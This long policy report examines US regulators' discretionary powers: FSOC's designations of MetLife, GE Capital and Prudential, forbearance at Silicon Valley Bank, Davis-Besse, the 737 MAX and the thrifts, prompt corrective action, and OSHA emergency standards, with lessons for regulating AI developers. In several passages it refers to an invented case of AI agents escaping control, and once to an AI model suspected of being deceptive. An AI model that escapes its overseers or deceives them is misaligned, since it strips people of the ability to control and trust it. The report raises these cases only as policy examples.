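MetLife was the only designated company to sue, as the law professor Hal Scott noted in The Washington Times (2016). Judge Collyer agreed with the council that MetLife was eligible for designation, and rejected the company's argument that its foreign business, which made up more than 30% of its assets, did not count as financial activity under the law. But she rescinded the designation because the council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it and had refused to consider costs.

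The council had departed from its guidance in two ways. First, when it wrote the rules, it told the public that some of its criteria, including borrowing and reliance on short-term funding, would measure how vulnerable a company was to financial trouble. With MetLife, it assumed the company was already in trouble and examined only the consequences. Second, the guidance defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. The council added up other firms' exposure to MetLife but did not estimate their losses or how those losses would destabilise markets.

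An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and explains it. The council denied changing its policy, and the judge found that this denial alone made its process "fatally flawed".

The ruling on costs was more contentious, because section 113 does not mention the cost of designation. The advocacy group Better Markets (2015) had argued in a brief to the court that Congress deliberately left out any requirement to weigh costs against benefits. Collyer reasoned that the expense of designation could make a company more vulnerable, and she relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a June 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court faulted the environmental regulator for ignoring costs. The council had voted six months before that decision.

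Of the four quantities in the previous section's formula, p × e × L > C, the council had studied only the harm that MetLife's distress might do (L). It had not assessed the probability of distress (p) and had refused to count the cost of designation (C). It also had no firm basis for estimating how much of the harm designation would avert (e), because that depended on standards that did not yet exist.

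Jacob Lew, the Treasury secretary and chair of the council, objected that the court had imposed requirements Congress never enacted (Courthouse News, *MetLife Escapes 'Too Big to Fail' Designation*). The law firm Paul, Weiss warned in *Resistance Is Not Always Futile* (2016) that the ruling could seriously hamper future designations if it stood. In The Washington Times, Scott replied to critics that the judge had found only that the council's decision failed the legal test and had not decided whether MetLife was dangerous.

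The council could therefore have tried again with better reasons. The government appealed instead, then dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration. No higher court decided whether section 113 requires the council to consider costs, and a district court's ruling does not bind other judges.

### Guidance that kept changing

The council publishes guidance on how it plans to use section 113. It has replaced the 2012 version twice and proposed a third replacement in March 2026. The statute's grounds for designation and its voting rule have stayed the same throughout, and the US Code's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* still contained them in September 2026.

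| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the council starts | Individual companies | Risky activities across the market | No fixed order | Risky activities across the market |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No commitment | Required | Dropped | Required |
| Likelihood of the company's distress | Among the criteria, but not assessed for MetLife | Assessed | Dropped | Assessed |
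| Meaning of "threat" | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

Starting with activities means looking for a dangerous practice wherever it occurs and asking existing regulators to deal with it. The council would designate a company only if that could not or did not solve the problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) that this would avoid singling out individual firms.

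A market-wide approach makes sense when many firms share a risk. If the council restricts one of them, customers may move to a competitor that does the same thing. In the invented case of the escaping AI agents, all forty incidents might come from a flaw in testing software that every developer uses, so an order against one developer would leave most of the danger in place. But a market-wide approach can be slower if several agencies have to cooperate, and it works poorly for a danger that comes from a single company.

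The proposal in the Federal Register would also give companies a chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary evaluation, the council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to finish within 180 days. It could also write to an existing regulator about a risk and ask for a reply by a set date, including what the regulator planned to do and when.

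The council would assess how likely a company was to fail, but it could act without finding failure "reasonably likely". This makes sense if the possible loss is very large, as the calculations in the previous section showed. The council has not settled how likely failure must be before it acts, and it asked for public comment on what threshold should lead to further action.

In the same document, the council acknowledges that the new steps may delay action against a threat that designation would handle better, and that changing the approach again also creates uncertainty. The law firm Debevoise, in *Back to the Future* (2026), concludes that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation.

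The proposal is not yet final, so the 2023 guidance still applies. The council voted unanimously to publish the proposal, according to *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), a statement from the Investment Company Institute, a fund industry group that welcomed it. In July, staff presented the public's comments, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury said the council would keep working towards a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that the council approved its budget and earlier minutes at its next reported meeting, on 29 September, but mentions no vote on the guidance.

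The council describes its guidance as non-binding, but MetLife won partly by showing that the council had not followed it. If the council promises to carry out an additional analysis, it therefore gives companies another possible ground for a lawsuit. The council can still depart from the guidance if it says so and gives good reasons, which is close to guided discretion. But the guidance has been unstable. Between 2019 and 2026 the council adopted a cost-benefit test, abandoned it and proposed to bring it back.

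### Was the power blocked or properly checked?

According to one reading of this record, procedure and politics made section 113 unusable. The MetLife decision took 17 months and then failed in court over a cost requirement that the statute doesn't mention. The Treasury secretary can veto any designation, and the council's approach has changed with the party in the White House. The 2026 proposal would add more steps.

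A recent audit gives some support to this view. CIGFO, a council of the inspectors general who audit federal agencies from within, examined the designation process from December 2019 to July 2024. Its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that FSOC's designations committee never met in that period, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not identified or selected any company for designation. Two other committees that monitored risks did meet regularly, and the auditors found no problem with FSOC's efforts to carry out section 113. They suggested changing the charter to require meetings of the designations committee only when a company is under in-depth review.

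However, the audit is weak evidence that the process worked. The auditors set out to judge whether the 2023 guidance was sufficient, but they reached no conclusion because the 2026 proposal was likely to change the process. Their favourable observations rest on documents, interviews with FSOC officials and a questionnaire to the council's member agencies, which had a stake in the findings.

On the other reading, both the power and the checks on it worked. General Electric announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of GE Capital. By June 2016, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and depended much less on short-term borrowing, so the council ended its designation. That was a success if designation led the company to become less dangerous, but General Electric also had commercial reasons to concentrate on manufacturing, so designation may not have been the only cause. MetLife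 announced in January 2016, while its case was still undecided, that it would separate much of its US retail business, citing the prospect of stricter capital requirements.

Prudential fits this account less well. It had more assets when the council released it in 2018 than when the council designated it in 2013. The council cited new analysis of how its failure would affect markets and stronger supervision by its home state as reasons for the release. Those may have been good reasons, but neither is evidence that the company made itself safer by shrinking.

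The courts were only partly responsible for this record. A judge ended one designation, and the council itself ended three. The 2023 guidance then removed the cost-benefit test and several other obstacles, but the council still designated no firms. The guidance had only a limited test, because the administration that adopted it had 14 months left in office, less time than the MetLife evaluation took.

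The lack of new designations could mean that no company posed a serious enough threat, or that one did and the council was unable or unwilling to act. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without knowing which companies the council considered and why it did not designate them. But the early stages of the MetLife evaluation were secret even from MetLife, and under the 2026 proposal much of the council's early work is expected to be "informal and nonpublic in nature". The council has good reason for secrecy, because news of an evaluation could make investors panic. A delayed or anonymised account of its decisions not to designate companies would reduce that danger and still let the public judge those decisions.

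### The clearing houses that stayed designated

The same council's designations under a similar power have lasted much longer. In July 2012, it designated eight payment and clearing utilities under another part of the Dodd-Frank Act. These companies run the systems through which financial firms pay each other and complete trades. They include the operator of CHIPS, a network for large payments in dollars, and the Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between buyers and sellers of stock options. All eight designations were still in force at the start of 2025.

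This power also depends on judgement. The council must decide whether a utility is "systemically important" by weighing factors such as the value of the transactions it handles and the effect its failure would have on markets, and no single number is decisive. To designate a utility, the council needs the same two-thirds majority, including the chair.

Several differences probably explain why these designations lasted. A clearing house's importance is easier to show, because a large share of a market's trades pass through it. The eight utilities already had federal supervisors, so the council did not have to bring in a new one. Designation could also benefit them, since it allowed the Federal Reserve to offer them accounts and, in unusual circumstances, emergency loans. A designated insurer received mainly new obligations, which some of its competitors did not have.

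The utilities show that officials can designate firms under a broad standard and keep them designated for years. They also suggest that discretion is easier to sustain when officials can easily demonstrate the danger and an experienced supervisor already exists.

### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Like finance, frontier AI has a few large firms whose failures could harm people who never dealt with them. With so few firms, officials can study each one closely, as the council's staff did with MetLife. A legislature can also authorise officials to act against a company that "could" become dangerous, before any accident and without proof that one is likely, as Congress did in Section 113.

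Officials have much worse measures of risk for AI than for finance. Financial regulators have audited accounts and established measures of borrowing and short-term debt, and they can use market prices to estimate how close a company is to default. Even so, MetLife and the council could not agree on whether the company was a threat. An official who suspects that an AI model is deceptive has no comparable data.

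AI developers also lack an established supervisor like the Federal Reserve, which already had examiners and long experience of setting requirements for banks. Without one, designation would impose no clear duties on a developer, and officials would struggle to show that it reduced the danger. The council's preferred approach of working through existing regulators would also achieve little if none of them had authority over the activity. The 2019 guidance gave this lack of authority as an example of when the council might, in rare cases, designate a company.

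Designation can also take too long. The council took 17 months to decide on MetLife. If the forty reports in the invented case kept doubling every quarter, there would be 1,280 a quarter after another 15 months. An AI law modelled on section 113 would need a deadline for the investigation as well as the hearing, or a temporary measure that officials could use while they investigated.

A designated AI developer might also find it harder to get its designation removed by shrinking, as GE Capital did. A lender can become less dangerous by selling loans and repaying debts, and officials can see both in its accounts. If an AI developer sells half its business, its model is as capable as before. To get the designation removed, it might have to restrict the model or show that its safeguards work, and officials would need a reliable way to check.

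## Why do regulators who see warning signs often fail to act?

Outsiders cannot tell whether FSOC has left a dangerous company alone since 2014, but after a disaster, investigators can usually read a regulator's files. Their reports show what the regulator knew, when it knew it and what it could have done. Forbearance is when a regulator chooses not to use a power against a firm it knows is in trouble or breaking the rules. Inquiries have documented forbearance, or something close to it, in banking, nuclear power and aviation.

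### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It invested much of its customers' money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of the deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to take their money out at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew over $40 billion, and California's bank regulator closed the bank the next day.

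The bank's main federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve, published a review of its own conduct that April. The reviewers counted 31 open supervisory findings (formal instructions to correct a weakness), about three times the number at similar banks. Six dated from November 2021 and concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to meet depositors' withdrawals. Three more, from May 2022, concerned the bank's board, risk management and internal audit. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and responded partly by switching to less cautious assumptions.

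Supervisors could lower the bank's ratings and take enforcement action, but they were slow to do either. A new team took over in 2021 and that autumn considered rating the bank's governance deficient. According to the Federal Reserve, staff decided they could not yet support a downgrade because another team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. They downgraded it in August 2022, which created a presumption of enforcement action, and they began to draft an agreement on what the bank had to fix. The drafting took more than seven months, and the bank failed before they delivered the agreement.

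Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher standard of proof and show due process. No written policy required this, but staff gathered more evidence than before and sometimes took no action. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement on its computer systems, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. They had also cut the hours scheduled for supervising the bank by over 40% between 2017 and 2020.

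This explanation deserves some caution. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review, which put part of the blame on policies from before his time (Semafor, *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*). *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the bank regulation blog bankregblog, describes the conclusions about the change of approach as the most interesting in the review but also "the most nebulous". In *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), a witness before a House committee argued instead that supervisors had been "plenty assertive", but about procedures rather than the risks that sank the bank.

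The list of findings partly supports that view. About a dozen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data and cybersecurity. Only one concerned interest rate risk, and supervisors opened it four months before the failure. But they had identified the liquidity problems 16 months before the run and still had not forced the bank to fix them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that the Fed had acted too slowly. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that supervisors had identified concerns as early as 2018 but never issued an enforcement action, and that the Fed's procedures for moving from a concern to enforcement were often unclear. The bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion.

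### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

In 2001, cracks were found in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel at a nuclear plant in South Carolina. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why the reactors were safe without an inspection. Inspecting the tubes would require a shutdown. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

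According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC knew that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, that FirstEnergy had not recently inspected all of its own tubes, and that one of FirstEnergy's managers had acknowledged a probable leak. The NRC can order a plant to shut down if the plant breaches important safety requirements and endangers the public, and a leak of this kind would have been a breach. But officials believed they needed direct proof of the leak, which nobody could get without shutting down the reactor, a situation GAO called a Catch-22.

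Staff therefore drafted an order on the ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. They had no guidance for such a decision, so they used the guidance for licence changes, which set out five safety principles. In mid-September they concluded that the plant failed four of the five, and later that it probably failed the remaining one too. By the end of November they had sent the commissioners the NRC's finished *Order Modifying License*, written to take effect immediately.

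The NRC then told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, name an operator who would start emergency cooling after an accident, and shut down for refuelling by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One official regarded the measures as "window dressing", and the NRC later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

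The NRC's own risk estimate did not support the delay. Staff put the chance that a tube would break loose and cause a serious loss of cooling water at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a loss would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Together, these put the added risk of core damage at about 1 in 18,500 a year, more than five times the level at which the NRC would normally refuse a licence change. GAO's consultants found that this estimate was too low because it left out corrosion. NRC officials answered that the extra risk would last only seven weeks and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants.

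In March 2002, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's six-inch steel lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The corrosion had probably taken several years, so the seven weeks may have made little difference to the size of the cavity, and the reactor ran without incident until it shut down. But the officials who let the reactor run for those seven weeks did not know the cavity was there.

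Their reasons remain disputed. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO could not settle the question because officials had kept no record of key meetings. The NRC (2004) also objected that GAO's draft report lacked balance.

### The forecast of more 737 MAX crashes

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and investigators later linked the crash to MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down. On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive reminding pilots how to handle an unexpected dive, without mentioning MCAS. On 3 December, FAA staff completed a risk analysis in which, according to FlightGlobal, they forecast 15 fatal accidents over the aircraft's service life if the flight control system wasn't changed.

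In December 2018, the FAA decided to rely on pilots until Boeing changed the 737 MAX's software, which it expected to take about seven months, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The FAA had the power to ground the plane but didn't use it until March 2019, three days after a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

That made the risk over the next seven months the most important number, and a lifetime forecast gives little information about it. If, for illustration, the 15 accidents were spread evenly over 30 years, there would be one every two years and about a 25% chance of at least one within seven months. The real chance would have been lower, because the MAX had entered service only in 2017 and Boeing had yet to build many of the planes in the forecast.

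The choice also depended on how quickly the FAA expected pilots to react. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency expected 99 out of 100 crews to respond successfully within 10 seconds. If only 90 did, ten crews would fail instead of one. According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), a member of Congress objected that those crews would also face "a cacophony" of alarms.

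The FAA told Roll Call that it had used the analysis to validate its directive, a decision it had made almost a month earlier. The agency's head, Steve Dickson, defended the directive at a hearing in December 2019, saying that "immediate aggressive action was being taken", according to Aerospace America. The FAA had indeed acted within days of the crash, but its remedy left the software unchanged and depended on a doubtful assumption about pilots.

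### Insolvent thrifts that stayed open

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, made long mortgages at fixed rates and funded them with deposits. When interest rates rose around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned on their loans. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, published by the federal agency that insures bank deposits (the FDIC), counts 415 insolvent thrifts with $220 billion in assets at the end of 1982. Regulators could close insolvent thrifts, but the fund that insured thrift deposits did not have enough money to pay off all their depositors. Instead, regulators lowered capital standards and hoped the thrifts would recover.

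The FDIC's figures on thrift failures show that regulators closed few thrifts at first and that the later closures cost much more. The last column, calculated from those figures, is the cost divided by the failed thrifts' assets.

| Year | Failures | Estimated cost | Cost per dollar of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 73 | $1.5 billion | 7 cents |
| 1983 | 51 | $0.4 billion | 3 cents |
| 1984 | 26 | $0.9 billion | 16 cents |
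| 1985 | 54 | $7.4 billion | 33 cents |
| 1986 | 65 | $9.1 billion | 52 cents |
| 1987 | 59 | $5.7 billion | 38 cents |
| 1988 | 190 | $46.7 billion | 48 cents |

The increase was partly due to falling property prices in some regions, and regulators may have closed the cheapest cases first. But delay can also raise costs, because an insolvent thrift with insured deposits has a strong incentive to gamble. Suppose a thrift owns assets worth $95 million and owes its depositors $100 million. Closing it now costs the insurer $5 million and leaves the owners with nothing. If the owners instead make an investment with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million, they keep $15 million if it succeeds, and the insurer pays $35 million if it fails. The investment loses money on average, but it gives the owners a chance of keeping something, and it raises the insurer's expected cost from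 $5 million to $17.5 million.

*The Cost of Buying Time* (1993), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimated that the whole clean-up would cost around $200 billion in 1990 dollars. A later tally in doc.surf's *Savings and loan crisis*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, is lower, at $123.8 billion for taxpayers and $29.1 billion for the thrift industry by the end of 1999. Both totals include some losses that already existed in 1982, so neither measures the cost of forbearance alone.

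### Why waiting is easier than acting

An order to stop costs a company money right away, and the company will complain, while the benefit is an accident that never happens. If the FAA had grounded the MAX in December 2018, airlines would have cancelled flights for months, and nobody could have proved that the order had saved 157 people in Ethiopia. Closing the insolvent thrifts in 1983 would have forced the government to admit a loss that year, while leaving them open hid the loss until later.

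Officials who have not agreed how much proof they need to act can always ask for more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted direct evidence of a leak, and the Federal Reserve's staff wanted a longer record before reversing a recent rating. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the NRC would probably never order a shutdown if it always required irrefutable proof. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, including how to weigh estimates of risk, but the NRC disagreed.

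Fear of litigation is harder to document. MetLife's court victory over FSOC gave financial regulators reason to fear lawsuits, and an official who expects to defend an order in court will want more evidence before issuing it. But the Fed's staff spoke to the reviewers about due process and the burden of proof, not lawsuits. Fear of losing in court may have been behind those concerns, but the review does not establish this.

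Much of the evidence also comes from the company that an order would hurt. FirstEnergy supplied the 1-in-370 figure in the NRC's risk estimate. The NRC considered the company a good performer, so it inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions, which made it less likely to find out if it was wrong. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. In the invented case of the escaping AI agents, the office would also depend on developers' reports.

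Companies can influence regulators more directly. The House Transportation Committee also found that Boeing had undue influence over FAA decisions and that Boeing employees carried out certification tasks for the agency. The committee's final report, summarised in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), lists "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" among the causes. The majority party's staff wrote the report, so it is a less neutral source than GAO. Regulators also have a practical reason to use a company's engineers, who often know the product best.

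Finally, an official can nearly always put off a decision for another week at little apparent risk. Suppose the office in the invented case still sees a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that a real danger has a 2% chance of striking in any given week. The chance of a disaster this week is 0.2%. Since a restriction would avert $50 billion of damage, waiting a week has an expected cost of $100 million, far less than the restriction's $2 billion cost. But if the office keeps putting off the decision for 26 weeks, a real danger has a 41% chance of striking, and the expected cost of waiting reaches about $2 billion.

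Quiet weeks are weak evidence that the agents are harmless. After 26 of them, the office should lower its estimate from 10% to about 6%, which is still above the 4% at which a restriction breaks even. An official who has waited half a year without incident will probably feel much safer than that estimate justifies.

### A rule that forces regulators to act

Congress responded to the thrift crisis with prompt corrective action, a 1991 law that bases bank regulators' duties on how much capital a bank has. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or their insurer. Regulators use several ratios to place each bank in one of five categories. The table shows the simplest ratio, capital as a share of total assets. The lowest category uses a slightly different measure of capital.

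| Category | Capital ratio | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must also take stronger steps, such as making the bank raise capital or replace its managers |
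| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The regulator must put the bank under outside control within 90 days, usually by closing it, unless it and the FDIC agree on a better course |

Under this law, regulators could not simply have left the 415 insolvent thrifts open. A thrift's accounts would have been enough to start the 90 days, without proof that the thrift was dangerous. Regulators would then have had to justify any further delay, which nobody required of them in the 1980s.

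The rule can still take effect too late, because a bank can be poorly managed and make bad loans for years before the losses reduce its reported capital. A bank that closes with capital of 2% owns more than it owes, so in theory closing it should cost the insurer nothing. But GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that more than 300 insured banks and thrifts had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. Many must have been much weaker than their capital ratios indicated.

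At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, supervisors gave the bank's capital planning and position their highest rating in August 2022 and again in October. The rules then in force let the bank leave $1.9 billion of unrealised losses out of its regulatory capital, so prompt corrective action did not require supervisors to intervene before the run. The bank failed two days after it announced that it needed to raise money.

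In 2011, GAO recommended that bank regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. They considered the idea but did not adopt it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks* (2024) describes how, after the 2023 bank failures, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers tied to unsafe practices that have not yet reduced a bank's capital. One such trigger could be a bank failing its own withdrawal test, which would have applied to Silicon Valley Bank eight months before the run. This trigger might also apply to many sound banks, so lawmakers would need to know how often sound banks fail the test before attaching a heavy obligation to it.

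Davis-Besse had a late trigger as well. The NRC's limit for leaks from an unknown source was one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak next to the cavity was about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. The NRC had set the limit in 1973, based on the leaks that technology could detect at the time.

### The move to narrow examiners' discretion

Since 2025, US bank regulators have been making it harder for examiners to act on a concern. The law lets regulators take enforcement action against an "unsafe or unsound practice", a broad standard that had no binding definition. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a definition in October 2025. They finalized the rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, on 27 August 2026, and it takes effect on 2 November.

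Under the new definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", a practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already caused material harm or, if continued, be likely to materially harm the bank's finances or present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule also sets a stricter standard for issuing "matters requiring attention", the type of finding that examiners issued repeatedly to Silicon Valley Bank. Examiners must now prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation, according to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine 'Unsafe or Unsound Practices' and Raise Bar for MRAs*. The Fed did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's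 *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Banks had complained for years that examiners were inconsistent, issued too many findings and criticised matters with no clear link to financial risk or a breach of law. Winthrop & Weinstine's *Regulators Raise the Bar* presents the rule as a response to those complaints. The think tank American Action Forum argues that examiners had stretched their discretion too far, and that banks often had to treat examiners' informal findings as orders.

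The record of Silicon Valley Bank supports part of this argument. An examiner who can raise fewer minor points may spend more time on the risks that could sink a bank. But the May 2022 findings on the bank's board, risk management and internal audit were about how people ran the bank, and they came before the worst of its financial trouble. Under the new standard, examiners would have to connect such weaknesses to material financial harm. They might have managed to do so for Silicon Valley Bank, but documenting the connection would have taken more time.

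The effect will depend largely on how the agencies interpret "likely". If it means more likely than not, a practice with a 10% chance of causing a $20 billion failure could fall outside that part of the definition, even though the expected loss is $2 billion. The words "material risk of loss" may give examiners more discretion. The agencies also plan to adjust both standards to each bank's risks.

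GAO recommends measurable criteria for when supervisors must escalate a concern, while the new rule limits when they may raise one. A regulator could do both, issuing fewer findings and setting a firm deadline for acting on each. According to GAO, the Fed accepted its recommendation for clearer criteria but had not carried it out by November 2024. FDIC officials told GAO that they intended to require examiners to escalate some concerns that, at the time, examiners only had to consider escalating.

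### What inquiries into disasters leave out

Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they rarely examine the warnings that came to nothing. Suppose 200 banks have alarming files and ten fail. Investigators who review those ten will find ignored warnings in every file, which makes inaction look inexcusable. But the other 190 banks had similar files and survived, and an order against each would have burdened it, perhaps with no benefit. The 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank are informative partly because the reviewers compared them with findings at other banks. Even so, the reviewers warned that the causes of a single failure are hard to separate.

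In their defence, NRC officials said they used the process behind the Davis-Besse decision for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. If nearly all of those turned out well, the process may be better than this case suggests. But many of the good outcomes may also have been due to luck, because a plant can run for years with a hidden weakness, as Davis-Besse did.

This problem affects the thrift figures less because they cover every failure in the industry, although they leave out the insolvent thrifts that recovered. Still, nobody can observe what would have happened if regulators had closed all 415 in 1983.

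Timely action leaves even less evidence of whether it was needed. By the time the NRC was debating Davis-Besse, French regulators had required thorough inspections of the same kind of tubes for years, and plant owners there replaced lids when they found signs of cracking. Japan replaced the lids it considered most at risk before anyone had found a crack in them. Those replacements may have prevented an accident, or they may have been an expensive precaution against cracks that would never have caused one.

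## How do emergency powers work, and what does due process require of them?

An emergency power lets officials act at once on a finding of serious danger, with the hearing shortened or held afterwards. The NRC drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse under such a power but never issued it. These powers exist because an accident may happen before the usual notices and hearings are over. They also let officials impose heavy losses on a company before anyone has heard its side, so legislatures and courts limit them.

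A law that creates an emergency power has to settle what officials must find, who makes the finding, what they may then do, how long the measure lasts and how the company can contest it. Four US powers differ on almost all of these points:

| | Workplace emergency standard | Driverless-car suspension | Mine stop order | Bank officer's suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Workers face "grave danger" from a toxic substance or new hazard, and the standard is necessary to protect them | The company's testing is an "unreasonable risk", or safety on the roads requires immediate suspension | The mine is an imminent danger to the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm | The officer faces a charge for a serious crime of dishonesty, and his staying may threaten depositors or public confidence |
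| Who decides | US Secretary of Labor | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | US Secretary of the Interior, through inspectors | The bank's federal regulator |
| Measure | New rules for every employer covered | A stop to one company's driverless cars | A stop to some or all of the mine's work | Exclusion from the bank's affairs |
| Duration | Six months, by which time a permanent standard is due | No set limit | Until the danger ends or an official lifts the order | Until the criminal case ends or the regulator lifts the suspension |
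| Hearing or review | No hearing first, but employers can go to court within 60 days | A hearing on request, with the suspension still in force | A hearing near the mine within 30 days | A hearing within 30 days of a request and a decision within another 60 |

The wording of the finding officials must make largely determines which dangers they can act on. An "imminent" danger must be close, and a "grave" one must be large. Under an "unreasonable" standard, officials can weigh the size and likelihood of the harm against the cost of acting, as in the formula p × e × L > C. The bank law leaves less to judgement, because regulators can use it only after prosecutors have brought a criminal charge.

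### Eleven emergency standards for workplaces

OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, normally takes years to write a rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022), 59 significant standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 93 months, including 39 months after OSHA published its proposal. An emergency standard takes effect on publication, without public comment. It also serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which OSHA must finish within six months. The agency has rarely worked that fast. In December 2021, it withdrew most of an emergency standard on Covid-19 in health care because six months had passed and no permanent standard was ready.

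OSHA issued 11 emergency standards between 1971 and March 2022:

| What happened in court | Emergency standards |
|---|---|
| Nobody challenged it | Asbestos (1971), vinyl chloride (1974), the pesticide DBCP (1977) |
| A court left it in force | Acrylonitrile (1978) |
| A court blocked part of it | Fourteen carcinogens (1973) |
| A court blocked it | Organophosphorus pesticides (1973), diving (1976), benzene (1977), asbestos (1983), Covid-19 vaccination and testing (2021) |
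| OSHA withdrew most of it before a ruling | Covid-19 in health care (2021) |

Of the eight challenged standards, courts blocked five completely and one in part. Two of the three unchallenged standards followed new evidence of injury. OSHA acted on vinyl chloride within weeks of learning that it had killed workers, and on DBCP within months of learning that even small amounts caused sterility. A claim of emergency is probably easier to accept when the harm is newly discovered and the victims are known.

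The vaccination standard failed because of its scope. It made employers with at least 100 staff require vaccination or weekly tests, which affected 84 million people. A federal appeals court blocked the standard the day after publication. Another appeals court lifted the block in December 2021, and the Supreme Court reinstated the block in January 2022. According to the Network for Public Health Law (2022), the majority reasoned that Congress had authorised OSHA to set workplace safety standards, "not broad public health measures". An office that used an old product safety law against an AI model could lose on the same ground, even if the danger was real.

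### The imminence problem

The 1983 asbestos case shows how a slow danger can fall outside an emergency power. OSHA wanted to cut the limit on asbestos in the air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. Using 11 studies of about 53,000 workers, it estimated that the lower limit would save 64 of every 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life. It also estimated that the six-month emergency standard would save at least 80 lives. OSHA (1983) insisted that the danger was grave even within those six months.

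The Fifth Circuit disagreed in *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1984). The judges accepted that asbestos was gravely dangerous, but counted only the harm from exposure during the six months the standard would last. That is one-ninetieth of a working life, and they found that estimates based on long-term studies were speculative for so short a period. OSHA's own data suggested that the standard might save closer to 40 lives than 80. The judges also thought that enforcing existing respirator rules would bring some of the benefit, so OSHA had not shown that the emergency standard was necessary.

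The six-month limit worked much like a requirement that the danger be "imminent", a word the statute does not use. A risk that builds slowly may never do enough harm in six months to count as an emergency, even though the harm adds up. OSHA estimated that every six months of exposure at the old limit would eventually kill 80 workers. At that rate, 520 workers would die if a permanent standard took the average 39 months after the proposal, or 260 on the lower estimate. OSHA's lawyer told the court that the agency could finish in a year, which would still mean 80 to 160 deaths.

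The ruling left OSHA some freedom. The judges said the agency does not have to wait for a death or for new information before it acts. They reasoned that if old evidence showed a grave danger, forbidding OSHA to act on it would only make its earlier delay worse.

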